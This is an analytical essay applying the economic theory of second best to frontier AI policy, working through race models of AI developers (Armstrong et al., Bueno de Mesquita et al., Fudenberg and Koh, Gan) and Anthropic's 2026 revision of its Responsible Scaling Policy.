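# Second-best policy for AI development: which partial measures help when a pause or full coordination is out of reach

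## The theory of second best

The term "second best" comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks outcomes by how well off people are. The first best is the outcome a planner would choose with control over every relevant decision. The second best is the best outcome still available when at least one condition for the first best can't be met. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, two economists at the London School of Economics, showed that reaching the second best does not generally mean meeting the conditions that can still be met. Meeting those one by one can leave people worse off.

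The result matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, because most available policies are partial. Many people who worry about the technology would choose a binding agreement among all developers, the companies and public bodies that train these models. Others would choose a general pause, which would stop capability research for a time. Neither is available now, but governments and companies can take smaller measures. One developer can slow down alone, a legislature can write safety rules for the developers under its jurisdiction, and a country can cut off a rival's supply of advanced chips. These policies are partial because they bind only some developers, countries or decisions. Each resembles a piece of the first best, but that resemblance is a poor guide to whether it helps.

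The theory grew out of work on trade policy. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) recalls reading an article on customs unions and noticing that economists, himself included, kept finding the same result in different settings without seeing how general it was. Lancaster had drawn a similar lesson from Paul Samuelson's *Foundations* and wrote out a proof the same afternoon. Harry Johnson, an editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, persuaded the two to write a joint article because he thought a bare proof would go unnoticed.

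The theory of second best challenges the advice to bring markets as close as possible to the ideal by fixing them one at a time. Economists had proved that perfectly competitive markets lead to an efficient outcome, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Real markets rarely if ever meet the conditions for that proof, so getting as close as possible seemed the natural goal. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) explains why this is appealing. In the problems the theorem covers, a small change in an option brings only a small change in its value, so it seems that a nearly ideal option must be nearly as good as the ideal.

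### The theorem

Lipsey and Lancaster wrote that when one condition for Pareto efficiency cannot be met, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The proof is short enough to outline.

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the quantities of n goods, W(x) the welfare they yield, and F(x) = 0 the limit on what the economy can produce. Write Wᵢ for the welfare from a little more of good i, and Fᵢ for the resources which that little more uses up. At the first best a unit of resources must do equally well wherever it goes, so Wᵢ = λFᵢ for every good, with the same λ throughout. Dividing the condition for good i by the condition for good n removes λ:

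Wᵢ / Wₙ = Fᵢ / Fₙ

The left side is the rate at which people would swap one good for the other and feel no worse off. The right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Now suppose that something holds the condition for good 1 away from its ideal value:

W₁ / Wₙ = k × F₁ / Fₙ, with k different from 1

A monopolist who charges k times its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) would have this effect. The planner now maximises W under two constraints, the limit on production and the blocked condition. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each, β to production and μ to the blocked condition, and the requirement for each good becomes

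Wᵢ = βFᵢ + μHᵢ

where Hᵢ is the effect of a little more of good i on the blocked condition, that is, on the difference W₁/Wₙ − k × F₁/Fₙ. Dividing by the requirement for good n, as before, gives

Wᵢ / Wₙ = (Fᵢ / Fₙ) × (1 + μHᵢ/βFᵢ) / (1 + μHₙ/βFₙ)

This is the first-best condition multiplied by a correction. That condition still holds for good i only if the correction equals 1, and in general nothing ensures that it does. Hᵢ depends on how good i interacts with goods 1 and n, in people's tastes and in production, and those interactions differ from good to good.

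If market i starts at its first-best setting, a small change causes almost no direct loss, because the welfare curve is flat near its maximum. But if good i interacts with the blocked market, the change also shifts output there, where the curve is not flat. A small shift in the right direction brings a gain roughly proportional to its size, which outweighs the direct loss. Some departure from the first-best setting in market i therefore raises welfare.

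A second-best problem arises only when a constraint prevents one of the first-best conditions from being met. A smaller budget, for instance, does not create one, because it leaves the form of those conditions unchanged. Wiens complains that political theorists tend to miss this distinction and treat any obstacle to the ideal as a second-best problem. Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote that their result covers all maximisation problems, so W, the quantity being maximised, could be the chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe.

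### When piecemeal correction still works

The correction disappears between two goods that do not affect the blocked condition. For such goods i and j, Hᵢ and Hⱼ are both zero, so Wᵢ/Wⱼ = Fᵢ/Fⱼ, as at the first best. The economists Davis and Whinston set out this exception, called separability, in 1965. Lipsey accepts it, since two unconnected parts of an economy can have no second-best relations with each other, but he says he knows of few, if any, demonstrated cases.

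With only two choices, the test depends on W₁₂, which measures how a little more x₁ changes the value of a little more x₂. Suppose x₁ is stuck at the wrong value and the planner can still choose x₂. For small errors in x₁, the best x₂ changes with x₁ at the rate −W₁₂/W₂₂, where W₂₂ is negative at a maximum. If W₁₂ is zero, x₂ should stay where it was. If W₁₂ is positive, too little x₁ calls for less x₂, and if W₁₂ is negative, it calls for more.

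Lipsey's customs-union example has the same structure. A small country produces one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. The duty on Z cannot change. Free trade would suggest no duty on Y, but the best duty depends on what people use Y with:

- If Y is a substitute for both X and Z, the best duty on it lies between zero and the duty on Z.
- If people consume Y together with X, the best duty on Y is higher than the duty on Z.
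- If they consume Y together with Z, the government should subsidise imports of Y, because cheaper Y pulls up the consumption of Z that the duty has depressed.

Piecemeal correction can do harm even when tastes are ordinary and distortions are modest. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012) models a simple economy with three goods that matter equally to consumers, one of which carries a 10 percent tax that nobody can remove. Abolishing the tax on a second good lowers welfare whenever that tax is below about 9.6 percent, because the two taxes had kept the relative price of the two goods roughly right. If the permanent tax is 100 percent, the threshold rises to 61 percent. The example is small and leaves out everything except taxes.

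Separability is unlikely to hold in frontier AI, because developers compete for the same customers and a catastrophe at one developer would also harm people outside it.

### A worked example: the polluting monopolist

In the classic case, "External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure" (1969), James Buchanan showed that a tax on pollution can lower welfare if the polluter is a monopolist. The numbers below are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic.

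A single factory can sell Q units at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 30 in damage to people who neither buy nor sell the product. Buyers value Q units at 100Q − Q²/2. Subtracting production costs of 20Q and damage of 30Q leaves welfare of 50Q − Q²/2, which peaks at Q = 50 with a value of 1,250.

Left alone, the monopolist ignores the damage and expands output until the revenue from one more unit, 100 − 2Q, falls to the unit cost of 20, which gives Q = 40. Two faults distort this output: monopoly lowers it to keep the price up, and free use of the air raises it. An economist who took the faults one at a time would break up the monopoly or charge the factory 30 per unit for the damage.

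| Policy | Price | Output | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Competition, no tax | 20 | 80 | 800 |
| Monopoly, tax of 30 | 75 | 25 | 937.5 |
| Competition, tax of 30 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| Monopoly, subsidy of 20 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |

Both remedies together reach the optimum, but either one alone does worse than leaving the factory as it was. The monopoly had unintentionally limited pollution by restricting output. Competition without a tax lowers the price to 20 and raises output far past the point where the damage outweighs the benefit. The tax without competition cuts the output of a producer who was already producing too little. The textbook chapter *Market Structure and Externalities* gives the general rule that a tax equal to the damage produces the social optimum in a competitive market but not in a non-competitive one.

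If the monopoly cannot be removed, the best single instrument is a subsidy of 20 per unit, rather than the textbook tax. It lowers the factory's effective unit cost to zero, so the monopolist chooses Q = 50. The government pays out 1,000, and the monopolist's profit rises from 1,600 to 2,500. The example makes the subsidy look better than it is, because the welfare measure treats money as costless to raise and equally valuable to whoever receives it. If the measure accounted for the cost of raising money or for who receives it, the best subsidy would be smaller, or perhaps zero.

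The answer also depends on the size of the damage. If the damage per unit is d, for any d below 80, the best tax on the monopolist is 2d − 80, which is a subsidy when d is below 40 and a tax when d is above it. At d = 60 the best tax is 40, compared with the textbook 60. Breaking up the monopoly without taxing the damage raises welfare if d is below 20 and lowers it if d is above 20. Someone who knew only that the factory was a monopoly and that it polluted would have to measure the damage before choosing a policy.

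### Does the theorem permit anything?

The theorem implies that sensible-looking corrections can do harm and odd-looking ones can help, so an advocate can cite it in support of nearly anything. Lipsey reports the charge that second best gives cover to "just about any crazy interventionist policy". An advocate can also use it to justify doing nothing, because nobody can list every distortion in an economy, so nobody can prove that a given correction will help. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a *Cato Journal* article, rejects the theory on similar grounds, arguing that it might suit blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the discussion of public questions.

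Lipsey concedes much of this. He thinks nobody can work out the first best for an actual economy, and that the second best is harder still. To the charge that second-best theory can justify almost any intervention, he replies that people abuse first-best theory too. For example, advisers tell a developing country to scrap its "distorting" sugar subsidies, and subsidised American sugar then wipes out the country's industry. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to depart from competition. That seems a reasonable rule for markets with a long record, but it is a judgement about markets and does not follow from the theorem.

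His more useful suggestion is to narrow the objective. It is usually impossible to establish whether a measure raises the welfare of a whole society, but often possible to establish whether it cuts emissions by a given amount at the least cost. For AI, this would mean asking whether a measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe, and trying to estimate its full effect on welfare only where the evidence is strong enough. The theorem also applies to the narrower objective, so interactions between distortions still matter, but there are fewer to trace.

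In 1971, the economist Arnold Harberger proposed another way to reduce the work of analysis. He argued that for a small policy change, an analyst need only look at activities that are already distorted and that the policy noticeably affects. Lipsey doubts that this shortens the list much in a national economy, where he estimates that close to 100 percent of activities are distorted. In frontier AI, at least the list of developers is short enough to write down.

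In 1977 Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a different solution, which he called third best, for a policy-maker who lacks information as well as control. Ng plots welfare against the setting of one policy, such as the tax on a single good, and assumes that each further step from the best setting does more damage than the last. A distortion elsewhere then moves the best setting, but the policy-maker cannot tell whether it has moved up or down, which Ng calls informational poverty. Changing the tax in the wrong direction loses more welfare than an equal change in the right direction gains, because the curve gets steeper farther from the best setting. With even odds, any change brings an expected loss, so the policy-maker should stay at the first-best setting.

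Lipsey, in *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, objects to the starting point of Ng's argument, because no real policy-maker begins in an economy where everything else is in order. If the starting point is instead today's tax, whatever its level, the same argument supports leaving that tax unchanged. Lipsey also disputes the shape of the curve. No tax on peanuts, however high, could drive a nation's welfare to zero, so the damage must level off, and past that point a gamble has a positive expected value. This second objection seems weaker, because in his own numerical example the curve changes shape only at a tax of about 106 percent, which he admits is of little practical value. Ng has replied that he never set out to refute second-best theory, and that whether a case counts as informational poverty depends on its context.

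Much of the dispute is about which value the government's uncertainty about the best tax is centred on. Suppose the loss is the square of the distance from the best tax, and the government now charges 10. If the best tax is equally likely to be −5 or 5, the expected loss is smallest at zero, and the government should abolish the tax, as Ng would advise. If the best tax is equally likely to be 5 or 15, the government should stay at 10, as Lipsey would advise. Each recommendation depends on a prior belief about the particular policy. Not knowing a measure's side effects is therefore not, by itself, a reason to copy the corresponding part of the first best.

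### What first best means for frontier AI

For frontier AI, the first best would be the choice of a planner who could set every developer's speed, safety effort and disclosure in every country, and who counted the gains to users and the losses to bystanders as well as the developers' own stakes. A common rule, meaning one speed limit that binds every developer, is the more modest goal usually used in its place. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes the two. The common rule in Gan's model maximises the developers' joint payoff, but leaves out customers' gains and the harm a catastrophe would do to people with no stake in the industry. Even this lesser goal looks infeasible to many. In the model, a voluntary pledge does not hold, because a developer that had promised to keep to the common pace would gain by speeding up again. The White House Accord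 on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. A binding limit would require someone to detect secret advances, and an agreement among competitors to hold back raises antitrust questions. No international authority exists to impose a limit on countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that every state would prefer coordinated restraint to a race with uncertain winners. That may be right, but the shared preference does not bind any state to hold back.

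### Three questions for a partial policy

The effect of correcting one distortion depends partly on whether it was limiting another. Breaking up the factory's monopoly corrected a real distortion but increased the pollution that the monopoly had held down. AI development has a comparable pair of distortions, since each developer ignores part of the danger it imposes on others and each gains by being first. A measure aimed at one of these can make the other worse.

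The effect of a partial policy depends on how the parties it does not bind respond. The factory had no competitors, so a tax's effect on its output was the total effect. A developer that slows down has rivals, and they may speed up and undo part of the slowdown. The share they undo is the leakage, which is negative if they slow down too. The sign and size of the leakage can decide whether a partial policy is worth having, and neither can be read from a diagram of the first best.

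Lipsey and Lancaster took the blocked condition as given, which is reasonable for a theorem, but the obstacles to an agreement on AI are political and may change. A limited measure could therefore affect what people can agree on later. If it builds the monitoring that a wider agreement would need, it might be a good policy even if it does modest harm this year. But it could also persuade an excluded rival that no agreement is worth signing, and then it might do more harm than good even if it lowers risk this year.

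## Why competing developers go faster than they would under a common rule

Economists have reasons to doubt that developers, left to themselves, choose the speed that is best for them as a group. If they did, a common rule would change nothing. Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled patent races, in which several companies spend money to be first with an invention. AI development resembles such a race because developers benefit from arriving early. Losing a patent race costs a company money but doesn't endanger anyone, so the four models below add a catastrophe that hits every developer, whoever causes it. They also provide a baseline for judging partial policies.

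### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of the four models. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report, and a journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

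A safe win is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where its rival would want to undercut it. If the leader wins with safety level s, the rival can expect s(1 − e). The rival could instead cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win the race, and expect about s − Δ. Undercutting does not pay as long as

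s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

Being less careful than this would gain the leader nothing, so its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a disaster risk of 0.6. A lead of 0.3 lowers the risk to 0.4, and a lead of 0.1 raises it to 0.8.

The risk benefits neither team. If both took full precautions, they would slow down by the same amount and the leader would still win. With a lead of 0.2, a common rule requiring full safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and its rival's from 0.2 to 0.5. The rule would fail without enforcement, because the rival could cut its safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect about 0.8 instead of 0.5.

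Under the formula, a longer lead or less enmity lowers the risk. Sharing the winnings would reduce enmity, since developers would lose less if a rival won. At a lead of 0.2, reducing enmity from 0.5 to 0.2 would give full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reaches a similar result for a windfall clause, a pledge by developers to share out extremely large profits. When no clear leader has emerged, such a clause can often make society safer and raise every developer's expected payoff. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra enmity and extra teams both make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' capabilities also makes a disaster more likely.

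The model exaggerates how much small differences matter, because the team with the highest c − s always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* varies how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and finds that races where it matters more are at least as dangerous as other races under most parameter values. Making small leads less decisive would therefore usually lower the risk but would not reverse the result. A more serious problem is that developers in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no reason to hurry except rivalry. A single team would take full precautions, so a common rule removes all of the risk. Real developers would also lose revenue and delay useful products by waiting, and some of the risk would remain even if they had no rivals.

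### Racing at negative expected value

The winner of that race gains something or, at worst, nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), by contrast, studies a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which each developer may prefer that nobody build it. AGI means systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each developer divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed raise its chance of reaching AGI first, while resources spent on safety lower the chance of a catastrophe but slow the developer down.

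Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the market exceeds a critical size, developers race to achieve AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. In smaller markets, they can expect to gain from it. Dziuda explained why they would race at a loss in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A developer that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so developers "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

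In an example with invented numbers, two evenly matched developers can each try to build AGI. If all goes well, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. There is a 40 percent chance that it ends in a catastrophe, in which case each loses 200. If neither builds it, both get zero.

Building AGI has a negative expected payoff even for the winner: 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But if the rival is going to build it anyway, a developer that stays out has an expected payoff of −80. If it joins the race, it has an even chance of −20 or −80, which averages −50 and is 30 better than staying out.

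The loss from the catastrophe does not affect that 30, which is half of 60 percent of 100. If the loss rises from 200 to 2,000, both options get worse by the same amount and the developer still joins. The same cancellation is central to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the standard theory of investment, an investor facing a costly and irreversible mistake does better to wait, and waiting becomes more valuable as the cost of the mistake rises. Fear of coming second makes waiting less valuable. A catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it had waited, so even an enormous one adds nothing to the case for waiting.

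The loss from a catastrophe cancels out completely only if joining leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose that a second competitor raises the probability of catastrophe from 40 to 45 percent. Joining is still better if the loss is 200, with an expected payoff of −62.5 against −80 for staying out, but it is worse if the loss is 2,000, at −872.5 against −800. The argument is therefore strongest for a developer that believes its participation makes little difference to the danger. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals might even think that joining reduces the danger.

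In the example, it is also stable for both developers to stay out. If each expects the other to abstain, neither wants to build AGI alone, because the expected payoff is −20. Both prefer abstaining together to racing, but a developer that abstains while its rival goes ahead ends up with −80.

This account may also explain why some executives warn the public about AI while spending billions of dollars to develop it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that a company may support industry-wide rules because they relieve it of the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up. The behaviour is therefore consistent with self-interest, but that doesn't establish what motivates any particular executive.

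### When rivals hold back without a rule

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The heads of several competing developers soon voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two developers that care only about profit would slow down without government involvement.

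In their model, each developer chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate g, which is below full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced developer is at or below the threshold. Once that developer passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) tends to grow with the distance above it. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits. Until then, a developer's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's advances, with α greater than β.

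Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. Under racing, both developers always go at full speed. Under pacing, developers that are level at the threshold advance together at speed g. If one is behind, it catches up at full speed, and the leader decides when to wait for it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither developer can gain by departing from it while the other keeps to it.

A trade-off between growth and danger determines which patterns are equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If both developers race instead of pacing, each advances faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is lower than this extra growth, racing is worth the danger for both developers.

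Slowing down alone costs more. A developer that paces while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, and the rival's continued progress goes on eating into its profits. Even a leader, whose restraint would remove the danger for as long as it stayed ahead, does this only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. These two cutoffs separate three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
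| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists because each developer's progress hurts the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs. From a tie at the threshold, each developer's payoff relative to its initial profit is 0.4 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race, so both prefer mutual pacing. But if its rival is committed to racing, a slight leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once.

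In this region, developers can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. The threat is credible because racing is also an equilibrium there. A common rule might then need little enforcement, since it would mainly need to assure each developer that the other will pace. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, both developers prefer to race, so a government that wanted them to pace would have to impose a rule against their wishes. It might still have good reason to do so, because the model counts only the developers' profits and leaves out harm to everyone else.

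Greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, so a measure that makes the technology somewhat safer can bring racing back. In the example, lowering the effective hazard from 1.1 to 0.9 would make racing an equilibrium again. Faster progress on safety favours restraint. It lowers both cutoffs because developers give up less growth before safety catches up. Patience also favours pacing, because the worst dangers of a race come late. However, when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, even safety progress close to full speed does not eliminate the racing equilibrium.

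Pacing also has to begin in time. A pause leaves existing systems in use, and those above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up. If safety is too far behind, pausing would mean a long wait without growth while the danger continued, so the leader prefers to keep racing. Developers that could have restrained each other early may therefore be unable to do so later. Hidden progress inside a developer also makes restraint harder to sustain.

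Fudenberg and Koh's conclusion looks more hopeful than the cancellation argument because a leader in their model can remove the danger by holding back, at least until its rival catches up. In the example with two AGI developers, the rival creates the same danger whatever the other developer does. Which case is closer to real AI development depends on how soon a rival could reach the level where the leader stopped. None of these models estimates that time from data.

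### From compute to catastrophe probability

Gan tries to estimate how much faster developers go than they would under a common rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. A capability index, F, runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Each developer divides its compute, meaning its chips, data centres and electricity, among serving customers (i), research that makes models more capable (x) and safety research (s):

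i + x + s = 1

The research share is x. Total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does with it. Capability then grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) measures how productive research is with the help of models of capability F. It is ten times higher at the end of the period than at the start, because AI speeds up AI research. The square root means that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. With a research share of 50 percent the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and capability passes the halfway mark after about 15 of them. Halving the research share delays the end only to 22.1 months, partly because of the square root and partly because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

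Safety research meanwhile builds up a stock of knowledge, S. In the baseline, developers give it 5 percent of their compute, and a year of work adds about 1.03 units. The hazard per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of keeping a model of capability F in use for another month. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. The step hazard rises with the speed of progress. A year's work produces 1.03 units of safety knowledge, which reduce both hazards at every later stage to about 36% of what they would otherwise be.

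The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of λ over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent. Three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the capability index, which takes only about three months to cross at full speed.

Slowing down therefore lets developers learn more about safety before they reach each stage, but it also exposes them to the state hazard for more months. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. At a research share of 50 percent, a month's delay lowers it by about 0.083, or 8.3 percent in Gan's units. If developers in this model learned nothing about safety during the delay, the value of a month would be negative at every research share, and slowing down would raise the risk.

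### The contest effect and the hazard externality

Gan then models competition among three such developers. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. If they get through the takeoff period, each has a business of a certain value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership, which makes up half the industry's total value. Arriving first improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A developer that arrives a year before both rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

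Each developer speeds up until the extra danger to itself equals its gain from arriving sooner. Let V be the value of a month, N the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of industry value, and κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds. By arriving a month earlier, one developer adds V/N to the cumulative hazard, since each accounts for an equal part of the industry's danger. It gains r from reaching its payoff sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds. It stops speeding up when

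V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all developers arrive together, so going faster improves nobody's odds of arriving first, and the rule accounts for the whole hazard. The best common speed is where V = r.

In the baseline, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. Under a common rule, developers would accept another month of delay whenever that month was worth at least 0.25 percent. A racing developer would accept it only if it was worth at least about 8.3 percent, or 33 times as much. Of that, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from the hazard externality (the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others), and 7.5 from the contest effect (the added incentive to arrive before a rival).

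Gan reports the results in the table directly, except for the takeoff period without the hazard externality, which follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest effect | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
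| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points. The contest effect's share of this drop depends on whether Gan removes the contest effect or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest effect first produces 91 percent of the drop. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the probability to 33 percent, and the contest effect accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the drop. The contest effect's average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

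The two forces, wanting the prize and ignoring most of the danger, multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance at the prize. The polluting monopolist's two faults offset each other, so removing either one alone did harm. In Gan's model each force makes the other worse, and removing either one brings most of the benefit of removing both. This is encouraging for partial policies, but only those that remove a force from the whole industry. When a single developer slows down, its rivals still want the prize and still ignore most of the danger they create.

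The contest effect also matters less when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise with a catastrophe probability of 25 percent at full speed, which a common rule would reduce to 3.8 percent. The contest effect then explains 69 percent of the gap when removed first and 20 percent when removed second. The average is 44 percent, which makes the hazard externality the larger force. The choice between softening competition and making developers answer for the harm they cause therefore depends partly on how dangerous the technology is.

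### What the numbers rest on

The baseline's 18 months, 75 percent and number of developers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. Gan took them from the group's worked example and did not estimate them from data. The pace of safety learning also rests on the group's judgement. The AI Futures Project judged that the catastrophe probability would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each developer's risk and the government capped it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause would lead to the same 40 percent and works out how productive safety research must be for that to happen.

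The research share of 50 percent is also an assumption, because Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing developers settle on it. The table's racing row is therefore an input to the model, and its agreement with the AI Futures Project does not confirm either of them. The contest effect's large contribution to the racing developer's 8.3 percent also results from the fit, since discounting and the hazard externality could explain only 0.75 points and Gan assigned the rest to the contest. The model does calculate the figures for the common rule and the shares of the probability gap, but they depend on the same inputs.

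The results depend heavily on some of those inputs. The fit determines only the product of κ and π, so a modest prize that goes almost automatically to the first to arrive fits as well as a huge prize that is only loosely tied to speed. If κ stays the same and the prize falls from half to a quarter of industry value, racing developers choose a research share of 8.4 percent and the catastrophe probability drops to 49 percent. If κ doubles, they put all the compute they can into research and the probability rises to 81 percent. Gan has no measurements of κ or the prize.

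The calibration also breaks down under some plausible assumptions. No value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium research share in any of these cases:

- The takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The danger is then so concentrated that going faster saves a good deal of exposure.
- The catastrophe probability at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push developers past 50 percent.
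- The 12-month pause leaves a catastrophe probability above about 49 percent, which means that safety research achieves too little.
- The state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total, so that waiting adds too much exposure.

The limits on takeoff length and catastrophe probability are the most troubling. Median forecasts of takeoff length from the AI Futures Project's own model run from 9 to 18 months, and some of these fall outside the range where the calibration works. Surveys of AI researchers give median catastrophe probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, which are also too low for the calibration to work. Gan replies that the relevant probability is the one given a full-speed takeoff, which should be higher than a general estimate. That seems right, but nobody knows how much higher it should be.

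Competition can still matter when a calibration fails. If κ keeps its baseline value and the takeoff period lasts only 9 or 12 months, developers race harder than before and put 95 percent of their compute into research. The calibration just cannot account for a research share of exactly 50 percent.

The common rule serves only the developers, so its 69 months are not a recommended schedule. Counting everyone else's losses in a catastrophe would favour going slower, while counting what customers lose by waiting for better models could favour going faster. The figure also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months for almost six years, growing nearly 3,000-fold, even while developers use almost none of it to improve their models. Gan counts no danger after the takeoff period, assuming that an AI that surpasses human scientists and is still under control could help keep its successors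 safe.

Finally, each developer in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it throughout. It therefore cannot respond when a rival breaks a voluntary pledge, so such a pledge always unravels. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain pacing by holding back as long as their rival does and going back to racing if it cheats. A pledge can therefore survive if the danger is great enough and each developer can see what the other is doing.

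## One developer slows down alone

Of the seven partial policies, slowing down alone is the only one a developer can adopt without anybody else's agreement. Anthropic once promised to do so under certain conditions. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help somebody make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards, and wait if they were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when its scaling outran its safety procedures.

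### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take whatever others do from those it thinks the whole industry would need. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which at the time meant roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety,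 and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It does not promise to delay in a close race with competitors who cannot make that argument.

Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gives three more reasons in a post announcing the change. The capability thresholds proved ambiguous, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. The research organisation RAND, for example, judges that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government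 help. Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

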